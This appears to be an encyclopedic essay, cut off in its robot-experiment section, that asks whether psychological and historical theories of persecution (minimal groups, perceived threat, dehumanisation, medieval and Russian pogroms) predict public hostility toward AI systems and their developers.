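# Group identity, dehumanisation and hostility toward AI systems and their developers

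## The theory of persecution and what it predicts

Persecution is sustained, severe harm to people because they belong to a group, carried out or tolerated by those with power over them. Psychologists and historians have developed an account in which people form a group identity, come to see a minority as a threat, deny its members full humanity and then harm them. They had ethnic and religious minorities in mind. People now direct hostility at artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their developers, through insults, vandalism, protest and sometimes violence. The question is whether the same account predicts this behaviour.

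The hostility has two targets, AI systems and their developers, and the theory may fit one but not the other. Nobody has established that an AI system feels anything, so someone who kicks over a delivery robot damages property and may frighten bystanders, but is not known to hurt the robot. Developers, the executives, engineers and researchers who make AI systems, are people who can be injured or killed. A person can see chatbots as an alien group without wishing programmers any harm, or attack an executive without thinking about the machines at all.

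### What counts as persecution

Lawyers have had to separate persecution from other kinds of harm because asylum claims depend on the difference. The US Board of Immigration Appeals (1985) required an applicant to show a well-founded fear of persecution on account of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. The words "on account of" make the attacker's motive part of the test. A robbery can be as brutal as a pogrom, but the robber wants the money and does not care whose it is. The Congressional Research Service reports that asylum claims based on gang violence frequently fail. In some of these cases the judges see general lawlessness. In others they find that the government is ineffective against the gangs, but not unable or unwilling to control them. As for severity, The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists acts that an international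 tribunal accepted as persecution in 2001 where the perpetrator intended to discriminate, including murder, imprisonment, deportation and the destruction of homes.

Dislike is not persecution because it is only an attitude. Protest usually aims to change a decision and does not hurt its opponents. Political violence is harder to classify, because a single attack can be as severe as anything on the tribunal's list. But an attack by one person, which the police investigate and the courts punish, is neither sustained nor tolerated by those in power. The attacker may still think as persecutors do, which is a separate question from whether the surrounding society lets the harm go on. When the target is a machine, only the question about psychology applies, because lawyers and historians use the word "persecution" for harm to people.

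### From categories to favouritism

The psychological account starts with people's tendency to favour their own side, which is much milder than hatred. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, published in 1971 by Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and three colleagues, reports a set of experiments on how little it takes to produce this tendency. In one version, the experimenters showed schoolboys aged 14 and 15 pairs of abstract paintings, then told each boy in private that he belonged to the group that preferred Klee or the group that preferred Kandinsky. They had assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group, the groups had no history or contact, and nobody could award anything to himself. Psychologists call these minimal groups. They call the group a person sees as "us" the ingroup, and a group that person sees as "them" an outgroup.

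Each boy then worked through a booklet. Every page showed a row of paired numbers, worth real money, and he had to choose one pair to divide between two anonymous boys, one from each group. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, reproduces a page with thirteen pairs. For a boy in the Kandinsky group, six of the thirteen looked like this:

| Points to own group | Points to other group | Own group's lead | Total paid out |
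|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| 10 | 7 | +3 | 17 |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |

A boy who wanted the most money for his own group would choose 19 points for his group and 25 for the other, and so would a boy who wanted the most for everybody. Choosing 7 and 1 makes sense only for someone who cares about the gap, since it puts his own group 6 points ahead but gives it 12 fewer points than it could have had. The boys did not typically choose that option. Their average choice lay between 13 each and 12 to 11, so on average they gave up six or seven points for their own group to be level or slightly ahead.

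Tajfel and his colleagues thought the wish to maximise the difference between the groups was the clearest influence on the awards. On this page alone, however, a preference for equality would produce nearly the same average. Another page that Brown reproduces gives better evidence of bias. Every pair on it adds up to 23, and the boys could have chosen an almost even split. On average they gave their own group 13 or 14 points and the other group 9 or 10, which is a real but modest bias. Brown concludes that people in these experiments try to be fair but still reliably give their own group more.

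Critics suspected that the boys had guessed what the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, replied that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always act on it. The bias also persisted when experimenters told participants that chance had decided the groups. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe a study published in 2025 that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis (a pooled review of earlier studies), which found that the bias grows most reliably when something, such as a sense of common fate, makes the group identity more prominent. Most participants in this research have been white, middle-class university students in rich countries, so the size of the effect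 elsewhere is less certain.

Tajfel and Turner built social identity theory to explain the result. The theory holds that people want to think well of themselves and that part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. Because people can judge a group's worth only by comparing it with other groups, they look for comparisons that favour their own group. According to the theory, they do this only when they see the group as part of who they are, the situation allows a comparison on something they value, and the other group seems worth comparing with.

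Turner tested part of this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another's. All believed the exercise measured verbal intelligence. The arts students, to whom verbal intelligence mattered, favoured their own group more than the science students did. If that carries over to machines, people should resent an AI system most where it does well at something they pride themselves on.

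### Loyalty without hatred

Awarding a few extra points to strangers in one's own group is very different from wishing outsiders harm. Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist William Graham Sumner claimed that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders grew up together, but Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that he was wrong. In a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, Brewer and Donald Campbell found that almost every group rated itself above the others for traits such as honesty and friendliness. But the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero.

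Brewer adds that minimal-group favouritism nearly disappears when participants hand out negative outcomes instead of rewards, which suggests that people readily help their own group but hesitate to hurt the other. This finding is less secure than it looked in 1999, because only some later studies reproduce it, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues. The East African result does not depend on it. Brewer also associates contempt and disgust with avoidance more than attack, and notes that groups have despised one another for long periods without going to war. Contempt becomes dangerous when close contact looms or when one group treats its own customs as absolute moral law, and above all when people believe that an outgroup threatens their group's interests or survival. Under that perceived threat, loyalty to the ingroup and hostility to the outgroup do begin to rise together.

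The Robbers Cave experiment (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*) is the classic demonstration of how competition affects relations between groups. Twenty-two boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma first formed two separate groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers. The experimenters then brought the groups together in contests that only one side could win. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the boys developed unfavourable attitudes and insulting stereotypes about the other group, and eventually avoided each other even during pleasant activities. Finally, the researchers gave both groups problems that neither could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's drinking water, and tension fell.

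Tajfel and Turner note two features of Sherif's camp studies that bear on persecution. In some of the studies, boys had made friends before the researchers put them in opposing groups, and those friendships dissolved easily. The conflict also had official standing, because the adults in charge of the camp had arranged it.

The psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan later distinguished realistic threats from symbolic ones. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to a group's safety, jobs, resources or power, whether or not the danger is real. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to its values, its identity or its sense of what makes it special. *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants (2005)* describes an experiment in which students read about an immigrant group that posed a realistic threat, a symbolic threat, both or neither. Attitudes were most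 negative among those who had read about both. Because the researchers chose what each student read, the result is evidence that threat causes negative attitudes. However, the experiment measured only students' stated attitudes.

AI could plausibly pose both kinds of threat to the same person. An illustrator may fear for her income and also feel that machine-made pictures diminish her craft. The theory does not predict whether she will blame the program, the company that trained it, or the client who stopped hiring her.

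### Denying people their humanity

Most people who feel threatened still do not attack anyone, because moral restraint holds them back. Dehumanisation, regarding or treating people as less than human, is thought to remove that restraint. Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, traces the idea to the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied massacres that authorities had sanctioned. Kelman argued that hostility leads to violence indirectly. The perpetrator stops seeing the victim as a distinct individual who makes choices and belongs to a community of people who care for one another, and then no longer feels compassion.

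Haslam argued that people have two ideas of humanness, and that perpetrators can deny their victims either one. The first consists of traits that set humans apart from animals, such as reason, refinement, self-control and moral sense. People who deny that others have these traits liken them to animals, as Nazi and Rwandan propagandists did when they called their victims vermin. The second consists of traits that people consider typical of humans, even if animals share them, such as warmth, emotional depth, curiosity and openness. People who deny that others have these traits liken them to objects or automata. Haslam found this mechanistic form of dehumanisation in writing about medicine and technology, and he thought it could occur without any conflict.

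Mechanistic dehumanisation denies people human qualities by likening them to machines. The idea is hard to apply to AI systems, which are already machines, and it is unclear whether anyone can dehumanise a machine at all. It applies more easily to developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) summarises research by the psychologist Susan Fiske, who links a similar kind of dehumanisation to groups that others see as competent but cold, and finds that envy accompanies it. A public that regards AI engineers as brilliant and unfeeling would be treating them as such a group.

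Mind perception is another way to describe the same denial, and it has the advantage of applying to both people and machines. Heather Gray and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers, found that people attribute minds to others along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Someone might attribute much agency but no experience to a chatbot, and so see it as a capable opponent that cannot be hurt.

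Several studies connect dehumanisation with support for harm. Naomi Struch and Shalom Schwartz asked Israelis about an ultra-Orthodox Jewish group. Haslam reports that those who perceived more conflict with the group endorsed more aggression against it, and that dehumanising views statistically accounted for part of that link. Favouritism toward their own group was unrelated to aggression, as Brewer would expect. Nour Kteily and three colleagues used a cruder measure, asking 201 Americans to place thirteen national, ethnic and religious groups along the familiar drawing of an ape evolving into a man. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* (2015) gives the scores as 91.5 out of 100 for Americans, 80.9 for Arabs and 77.6 for Muslims. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the gap between Americans and Arabs widened from about 10 points to nearly 16, but six months later it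 had returned to roughly its earlier size. People who placed Arabs lower were more likely to support drone strikes in the Middle East and to endorse a call for revenge on all Muslims.

The researchers questioned different people before and after the bombing, so they could not be certain that the bombing caused the change. Scholars still dispute whether dehumanisation causes violence, helps people excuse it afterwards or merely occurs alongside it, and correlations of this sort cannot settle the question.

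### Officials and crowds

The historian R. I. Moore has done most to challenge the idea, which a psychological account can suggest, that persecution starts with popular fear. In *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (2007, first published in 1987), he argues that medieval Europe's treatment of heretics, Jews, lepers and other minorities followed a single pattern, too similar across the groups for each to have a separate explanation. According to *The War on Heresy* (2012), a review in *America* of one of his later books, earlier historians had commonly traced the official persecutions either to a superstitious popular urge to root out deviance or to rulers who wanted orderly trials in place of lynch mobs.

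Moore (2004), in *The war against heresy in medieval Europe*, found no accusation of heresy in tenth-century records. The first people burned as heretics in Europe, courtiers at Orléans in 1022, were casualties of a dynastic feud. Then, between 1139 and 1145, two of the most influential churchmen in Europe, Peter the Venerable and Bernard of Clairvaux, began to describe popular heresy as a menace to the faith. Moore calls their alarm disproportionate to both the real threat and the threat people perceived at the time. In 1184 the pope and emperor decreed severe penalties for heresy. Bishops had to hunt for heretics regularly or fall under suspicion themselves. Special inquisitors later took over, and they could withhold the evidence and the witnesses' names from the accused. One of them, Bernard Gui, sent 41 of the 630 people in his records to the stake. Most of the rest received lesser penalties,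 such as prison, loss of property or a badge of shame on their clothes.

Crowds also attacked people accused of heresy. Moore mentions that the townspeople of St Gilles threw the preacher Peter of Bruys on to a bonfire, and that a crowd at Soissons nearly stoned Peter Abelard and his pupils in 1121. But mobs disperse, and it took clerks, courts and confiscations to keep up the pressure for generations. By Moore's account, the inquisitors' methods also helped to manufacture the conspiracy they were looking for. Arnold (2018), in *Persecution and Power in Medieval Europe*, cautions against reading this as an indictment of the Church as such, since Moore was criticising the courtly clerics who worked in government. Arnold also thinks that later research has changed parts of Moore's account but left intact its central question of how persecution served those in power. Anyone applying the theory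 today would therefore study the authorities at least as closely as the angry public.

### Six predictions

Put together, the psychology and the history yield six predictions. Each can fail.

1. People see the target as a group, and they feel their own group identity more strongly when they face it. They talk of "the machines" or "the tech people" on one side, and of humans, artists or working people on the other.
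2. Perceived threat predicts hostility. Those who see the greatest danger to their livelihood, their safety or their sense of what makes them special are the most hostile, whether or not they have the facts right.
3. Denying the target humanity or mind predicts support for harming it. If people who regard developers as cold automata are no readier than others to see them hurt, the prediction is wrong for developers.
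4. Any member becomes a target, whatever that member did. Tajfel and Turner wrote that in intense conflict people treat outsiders as "undifferentiated items in a unified social category". A junior employee would then be at as much risk as the chief executive, and a harmless robot as much as a dangerous one.
5. Authorities or social norms permit the harm, and the victims lack protection. Police look away, courts excuse, neighbours approve, or the state does the harm itself.
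6. Words lead to exclusion and then to violence. Insults come first, next the loss of work, services or a place in public life, and physical attacks after that.

Some of these predictions are better tests than others. Those about group feeling and threat fit almost any quarrel, including a strike or a planning dispute, so a match there proves little. Indiscriminate targeting and official tolerance are much rarer, and they are what made the medieval persecutions so terrible. The order of events in the last prediction is the easiest to see in hindsight and to misjudge in advance, because most insults lead nowhere and nobody records them.

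### Rival explanations

Three other sources of hostility compete with the theory in almost every case that involves AI. People may have a grievance about conduct, such as a company using their work without asking or a manager replacing them with software. There may be a conflict of interests, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and this can start a fight even when neither side thinks ill of the other. Or the hostility may be a sound response to real danger, because opposing a hazardous technology when the evidence supports the fear is not prejudice.

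Persecution differs from rival explanations in predicting that hostility depends on the target's group membership rather than its conduct. If hostility depends on conduct, it should fall only on those who made the decision, and it should ease when the conduct stops or somebody pays compensation. If it depends on membership, it should fall on members regardless of who made the decision, and ending the conduct or paying compensation should make little difference. AI systems allow a cleaner test. Researchers can show people the same picture or advice, tell only some of them that an AI system produced it, and compare their reactions. A difference between the two groups cannot come from the quality of the work, although it might still reflect a complaint about how companies build such systems.

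Assessing danger also requires comparing the size of the alarm with the size of the threat. Moore could do this for the 1140s with eight and a half centuries of hindsight. Experts disagree about how large the threat from AI is, which leaves much more room to overestimate or underestimate it in good faith.

The explanations can also overlap in real cases. Brewer describes a 1998 study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing. The more strongly participants identified with their own group, the more negative their attitudes toward Afrikaners, but their group identity was unrelated to their attitudes toward English-speaking whites or whites in general. Duckitt and Mphuthing concluded that prejudice rooted in a perceived conflict works differently from prejudice that is not. The hostility had a specific target and a history behind it, yet it was still linked to group identity.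 A real quarrel can therefore coexist with thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and finding one does not rule out the other.

The test needs some care with developers, because being a developer is partly a matter of what one does. Unlike members of an ethnic group, developers chose their work and can leave it. Someone who believes that building advanced AI is reckless has a complaint about the conduct of everyone who knowingly takes part, which may be thousands of people. The complaint is no longer about conduct when it extends to people who had no part in the work, such as an office cleaner or an engineer's children.

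## How well the theory explains the persecution of human minorities

Between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century, Europeans expelled or massacred Jewish communities in hundreds of towns. Enough records survive for economists to compare the places and years in which persecution broke out with those in which Jews lived in peace. These comparisons test whether threat leads to persecution outside the laboratory. They also help show whether the attackers cared more about who the victims were or about something the victims had done.

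### Cold summers, plague and weak rulers

In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, the economists Anderson, Johnson and Koyama used the weather to test whether hardship contributes to persecution. Cold summers ruin grain, and hatred of Jews doesn't affect the weather, so if persecution tends to follow cold years, hardship is probably one of its causes. They collected 1,366 persecutions (821 expulsions and 545 pogroms, or mob attacks) in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 from the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*. They matched each city with estimates of its April to September temperature, which climate scientists had worked out from tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents.

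In a typical five-year period, a city with a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of persecuting it. After five years in which the growing season was a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%. Temperatures in later years were not related to persecution in this way, as one would expect if the cold contributed to it. The size of the effect is less certain. Excluding the national expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 reduces the increase to about half a percentage point. When the economists analysed single years and allowed for changes common to all of Europe, they could no longer clearly distinguish the effect from zero. Even on the higher estimate, most cold periods were not followed by persecution.

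Persecution depended heavily on the ruler's willingness and ability to protect Jews. Medieval kings taxed Jewish lenders heavily in return for protection, which gave them a financial reason to provide it. In 1315 the French crown let Jews resettle in France on condition that they lent money and served as its fiscal agents. Harvests then failed repeatedly until 1321. In 1320 a peasant movement, the Shepherds' Crusade, attacked royal castles in the north, then moved south and attacked Jews across Languedoc. The king protected Jews where he could, and the massacres took place where his authority was weak. Across the whole period, Anderson and colleagues found that cold weather had roughly twice the effect on persecution in regions with weak states. After about 1600 the link between cold and persecution disappeared. Stronger states may explain this, but so may better grain markets and the movement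 of many Jews to eastern Europe.

Rulers could endanger minorities through their own decisions as well as through weakness. Three-fifths of the events in the data are expulsions, which required an official decision, and a ruler short of money could take Jewish property for himself. Moore's inquisitors, who built a system for finding heretics, are a third case. All three fit the prediction that persecution needs the authorities' permission, although a king who cannot stop a mob is very different from one who signs an expulsion order.

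The Black Death complicates the prediction about threat. The plague killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Interrogators tortured Jews into confessing that they had caused it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied 124 towns that had a Jewish community and for which they could estimate plague deaths. About half of these towns persecuted their Jews. The worst-hit towns were less likely to do so than towns where fewer people died, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear and grief alone had driven the violence.

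Jedwab and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. The more people died, the more reason survivors had to punish whoever they held responsible. But trade and credit were also collapsing, and a town that had lost half its people could less easily do without its lenders and merchants. For a given death rate, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or served the trading sector, and more likely where people were inclined to believe the accusations against Jews, for instance because similar charges had been made nearby in the past. High mortality also seems to have protected Jews less in towns that the plague first reached at Christmastide or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. Persecution therefore depended at least as much on whom people blamed, and whether they needed them, as on how badly they had suffered.

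### Debts and pogroms in the Russian Empire

From the 1790s until 1917, the Russian Empire confined most of its Jews to the Pale of Settlement, a territory that stretched from present-day Latvia to Ukraine, and barred them from farming in most of it. Many turned to trade. According to the 1897 census, Jews were 11% of the Pale's population but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders.

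Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, divided a map of the Pale of Settlement into 576 squares. For each square and each year from 1800 to 1927, they recorded whether there was a pogrom, whether crops failed or grain prices jumped, and whether the Russian empire was in political turmoil, such as a revolution, a lost war or the aftermath of a tsar's assassination. On average, a square had a 0.5% chance of a pogrom in a given year. During turmoil, a local crop failure added 2.9 percentage points to this chance and a sharp rise in grain prices added 3.8. In calmer times, neither made a difference. The famine of 1891, the largest in the empire's history, did not cause ethnic violence.

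Even when both kinds of economic shock struck during a political crisis, the estimated chance of a pogrom was zero in places with no Jewish moneylenders and few Jewish grain traders. It was 12.5% where all the moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish. A large Jewish share of other occupations, including trade in goods other than farm produce, did not raise the risk.

The economists think debt connects these facts. In normal times, a lender whose customers had lost their crops would postpone or forgive their debts because he wanted their business in later years. Political turmoil weakened this incentive by making future trade uncertain. After the assassination of Alexander II in 1881, for example, peasants feared that the new tsar would bring back serfdom, and a lender could not know whether his debtors would be free to trade with him the following year. Lenders therefore wanted their money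 at once, when debtors could not pay, and the debtors turned to violence.

On this account, the pogroms began as a conflict of interests. Grosfeld and colleagues argue that their evidence contradicts the usual idea of scapegoating, in which people blame a group for a misfortune it did not cause, or caused only in small part. People who blamed Jews in general for a bad harvest would have had no reason to care whether the Jews in their own town were moneylenders or shoemakers. However, Jews might have gone into lending where their neighbours already hated them most. To check this, the researchers mapped earlier anti-Jewish violence and the places where publishers had printed antisemitic books. Once they allowed for how far Jews and non-Jews worked in separate trades generally, neither measure was related to the Jewish share of lending or grain trading.

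Debt explains where and when the pogroms happened better than it explains whom the rioters attacked. In Balta in 1882 they pillaged about 1,200 houses and shops, and in Odessa in October 1905 they killed at least 300 people. It is unlikely that most of these victims were creditors. Many rioters justified the attacks with the blood libel, the legend that Jews murdered Christian children, and the economists do not deny that antisemitism was common throughout the Pale. Disputes with some Jews over money seem to have started the violence, but the rioters then attacked Jews as a group.

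Lending protected Jews in 1348 but endangered them in 1881. One way to reconcile these results is that a useful minority is safe as long as the majority expects to keep needing it. Survivors of the plague could expect to need credit for years. Russian debtors in a political crisis had no such confidence about the future and focused on the demand for payment.

### Middleman minorities and envied groups

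Jews in the Pale are a standard example of a middleman minority, a group concentrated in commerce, lending or a skilled trade that is economically visible but politically weak. The sociologist Edna Bonacich compared such groups around the world, including the Chinese in Southeast Asia, Indians in East Africa and Armenians in Turkey. Her paper *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (1973) reports two explanations that earlier writers had offered for their position. One was that discrimination had pushed these groups out of more desirable work. The other was that in societies with a wide gap between a ruling elite and the mass of the people, outsiders could deal with both. The outsiders also served as a buffer for the elite, because peasants directed their anger at the moneylender or rent collector, whom they met far more often than the landlord.

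Bonacich thought neither explanation went far enough, because middleman minorities outlast the societies that first made use of them. Her theory starts with migrants who intend to go home. They save hard, choose work that does not tie up their money in land or factories, and rely on relatives and fellow migrants for loans and cheap labour. In San Francisco in 1909, employees of Japanese laundries worked 60 to 72 hours a week, compared with 49 in white-owned laundries, and were paid less. Businesses run this way can undercut their rivals and come to dominate a trade. In Jamaica in 1943, nearly 64% of the Chinese worked in trade, compared with about 2% of the whole population. The success and separateness of these minorities provoke hostility, which gives them more reason to keep apart.

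The psychologist Peter Glick argues that people who want an explanation for a disaster look for someone capable of having caused it, so they blame groups that they envy and consider competent, powerful and hostile to them. An older view held that an angry majority picks on whichever group is too weak to hit back. Russian Jews do not fit the envy part of Glick's argument well, because most were poor, and the lenders and grain traders whose presence predicted pogroms were no richer than other Jewish traders whose presence did not. But his argument depends on a group's reputation, and records of harvests and occupations cannot show whom people believed to be powerful.

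AI developers can seem to fit both accounts. They are a small group with specialised skills, they dominate a trade that affects almost everyone, and some have become very rich from it. They may also appear competent but cold, the combination that Fiske links to envy. If unemployment rises, they are an obvious group to blame.

AI developers resemble middleman minorities less than they appear to. The minorities Bonacich describes share family ties, a language and often a religion, whereas developers share only an occupation. Developers also have political protection that a middleman minority by definition lacks. A Russian peasant might owe money to a lender who lived nearby, but most people who fear for their jobs have never dealt with an AI developer.

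Glick's account transfers more easily, since it depends only on what people believe about a group's power and intentions. But it cannot be used to determine whether blaming developers is scapegoating. Developers, unlike the Jews who were falsely blamed for the plague, do make the systems that people worry about, so the answer depends on how much of a given harm those systems have done.

### Does dehumanisation lead to violence?

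A quarrel over debt gives a man a motive to attack his creditor, but not to kill the creditor's neighbours. According to the theory, dehumanisation makes the wider killing possible. Psychologists often measure dehumanisation with the "Ascent of Man" scale, an ape-to-man drawing used by Kteily, Emile Bruneau and their colleagues. Researchers have since given the scale to thousands of people in dozens of countries, and low ratings of a group are consistently associated with support for harming its members, including through war crimes.

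Critics reply that people who rate their enemies as half-ape may simply hate them. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate dehumanisation from dislike. It first pooled 120 existing studies with 128,022 participants. Support for violence correlated at 0.35 with dehumanisation and 0.16 with dislike. In an analysis that included both, dehumanisation still predicted support for violence and dislike added almost nothing. The comparison was not quite fair, because most of the studies measured dislike with mild questions, such as how warm or cold people felt towards the group. Nearly all the data also came from the United States, Britain and Germany.

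The team, which included the psychologist Michele Gelfand, therefore ran new surveys with 3,773 people, most of them from groups in conflict with each other. This time they also asked about hatred, contempt and disgust, and about whether the other group was evil or stupid. They asked about violence directly. Israelis and Palestinians, surveyed a month after the Hamas attack of October 2023, rated how far they agreed that their side should kill everyone on the other side.

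| Who rated whom | Correlation between dehumanisation and support for violence | Link that remained after allowing for dislike and other factors | Strong dehumanisers who meant it literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans: Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists, paedophiles | 0.64 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Russians: Ukrainians | 0.48 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Ukrainians: Russians | 0.47 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Israelis: Palestinians | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54% |
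| Palestinians: Israelis | 0.54 | 0.35 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus: Muslims | 0.46 | 0.14 | 56% |
| Indian Muslims: Hindus | 0.55 | 0.25 | 56% |

The link weakened when the researchers controlled for dislike, but it remained in every sample. The last column covers people who rated the other group's humanity at 70 or less out of 100. Landry and colleagues asked them whether they meant this figuratively, and 59% overall said they really did believe, in some sense, that the group was less than human. These people supported violence more strongly than those who meant it figuratively, even when both disliked the group equally.

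Surveys cannot show which attitude causes the other, so the team added an experiment with 753 Americans. Some of them read an article and watched interviews about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or regretted the invasion of Ukraine. The others saw nothing. The first group dehumanised Russian soldiers less, and their support for war crimes against the soldiers was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale. In a statistical analysis, reduced dehumanisation accounted for more of this difference than any change in dislike did. However, the material also made people dislike the soldiers less, and the researchers measured all these attitudes in one sitting, so they could not be sure that dehumanisation fell first and support for violence followed. The studies also measured only what participants said they would support, not violent behaviour.

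The psychologist Harriet Over set out seven challenges to the dehumanisation hypothesis in 2021. She points out that propagandists also call their victims criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. Propagandists sometimes compare people they approve of to non-human things, too. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023) cites a notorious Nazi book that likened good people to good mushrooms and bad people to poisonous ones.

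The psychologists Enock and Over then tested how animal slurs affect an audience. They had 208 people in Britain read voters' unfavourable remarks about two invented political parties. The remarks about one party also called its members animals such as rats, snakes and cockroaches. On a scale of 0 to 100, support for harming a party averaged 58 with the slurs and 47 without them. Yet participants attributed uniquely human traits to both parties equally. They did think members of the party targeted by slurs had fewer good qualities and more bad ones, and the people whose opinion fell furthest were the ones who became readier to harm it. Enock and Over conclude that slurs work by making a group seem unpleasant. The harms were mild, such as signing a petition to dissolve the party or limiting its funding, so the experiment cannot show that slurs promote killing in the same way.

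How well dehumanisation explains killing may depend on the killers' motives. In 2017 Rai, Valdesolo and Graham reported that dehumanisation increased support for instrumental violence, which people commit to gain something, but not for moral violence, which they commit because they think the victim deserves it. A robber may find it easier to hurt someone whose feelings he ignores, but someone who wants revenge needs a victim who can understand the punishment and suffer from it. In 2022 Landry, Orr and Mere found a related pattern in Nazi propaganda, which portrayed Jews as having more agency once the mass killing had begun. This fits the image of a dangerous conspirator better than that of a mindless pest.

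The philosopher Ben Phillips thinks that both sides can be right, because the word "human" has two meanings. His paper *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* describes an earlier experiment about Jim, an evil member of our species, and Xanthon, a kind and generous alien. Participants tended to agree that Jim was biologically human but not "a true human" in a deeper sense, and that Xanthon was a true human but not a biological one. The Nazis could therefore have known that Jews were biologically human and still have denied that they were truly human, because they believed Jews were evil. On this view, calling someone a criminal or a traitor can itself be a way of dehumanising them.

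The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that any serious criticism would then count as dehumanisation, since an ideal person would have no serious faults. In reply, Phillips asked participants to rate two men, one named Michael, who is morally perfect, and one named William, who tries to be good but sometimes lies or cheats. They rated Michael closer to the ideal human (76 against 56 out of 100) but William closer to a true human (84 against 65). People evidently do not use "true human" merely as a compliment. In a further study, Phillips found that denying a group true humanity predicted hostility towards it even after he controlled for dislike.

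That answers part of Bloom's objection. But someone can sincerely, and sometimes correctly, judge another person to be wicked, and on Phillips's account this judgement may count as dehumanisation. If it does, everyone who thinks an AI executive is evil has dehumanised him, and the prediction that dehumanisers support violence becomes very hard to distinguish from the observation that angry people do. It would be fairer to test attitudes to developers as Landry's team did, by asking people directly whether they regard developers as less than human, measuring anger and moral condemnation separately, and checking whether regarding developers as less than human still predicts support for harm once the other two are accounted for.

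### Which predictions hold for humans

The prediction about threat has good support. Experiments like the one on immigrants show that perceived threat worsens attitudes, and the weather and harvest studies show that hardship can lead to expulsions and killings. However, the weather and harvest studies measured temperatures and prices rather than people's fears, so they could not separate the effect of feeling threatened from the effects of hunger and debt. A 2025 simulation with language models playing members of rival groups also pointed to realistic threat, but this is weak support because such models learn from human writing and may only repeat what people have written about conflict.

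There is also good evidence that persecution is worse where victims lack protection, although it can happen even when attackers risk punishment. The Russian state could and did punish rioters in the pogroms of 1881–82 and those around the 1905 revolution, but the risk of punishment did not deter them. After 1917 the courts and police collapsed and the violence grew worse. The pogrom at Proskurov in February 1919 killed as many as 1,700 people.

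Dehumanisation reliably predicts which people will endorse violence, but it has not been proven to make anyone commit it. It probably matters less when attackers want revenge than when they want something the victim has. Research on group identity provides strong evidence that people favour their own group, even when groups are formed at random. None of the historical studies measured how strongly attackers identified with their own group, so they cannot show that this identification grew before the violence.

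Rioters in pogroms do attack indiscriminately, but the Russian evidence qualifies the theory's prediction that any member of a group becomes a target regardless of what that person did. The occupations of some Jews helped determine which communities were in danger, even if the rioters then attacked Jews there regardless of occupation.

The predicted order of events, from insults to exclusion to violence, has the least support. The experiment on animal slurs tested only how words affect attitudes. Accusations did make persecution more likely during the Black Death, but exclusion did not always come between the accusations and the killing. In France the order was partly reversed, because the crown had let Jews return five years before the massacres of 1320.

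## Experiments on whether people treat AI as a rival group

Experiments on AI allow a more direct test of the predictions about group identity, threat and the denial of mind. Psychologists can ask participants how strongly they identify with their own group and how much mind they see in an AI, whereas nobody asked the attackers in a pogrom such questions. They can also randomly vary how they describe a machine. However, nearly all of these experiments concern machines rather than their developers.

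### Whose side the robot is on

The theory holds only if people see humans as one group and machines as another. In early experiments with robots, people did not always do so. Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal group*, introduced 45 people to NAO, a small humanoid robot, as a member of either their own group or another. People who shared a group with NAO liked it better and saw it as more human. They were also more willing to interact with robots in general.

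National labels had a similar effect. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012), in *Social categorization of social robots*, showed 78 German students identical pictures of a robot. Half the students read that it was called Armin, a typical German name, and came from Germany. The other half read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and that a Turkish university had developed it. The students thought Armin was warmer, better designed and more likely to have a mind, and they were more willing to live with it. Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, points out that the researchers did not measure prejudice against Turkish people. The students may therefore have been transferring an existing prejudice to the robot or favouring a product from home.

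In both experiments, some robots were on the participants' own side. People may therefore start to treat machines in general as "them" only when something makes the difference between humans and machines matter more than other differences.

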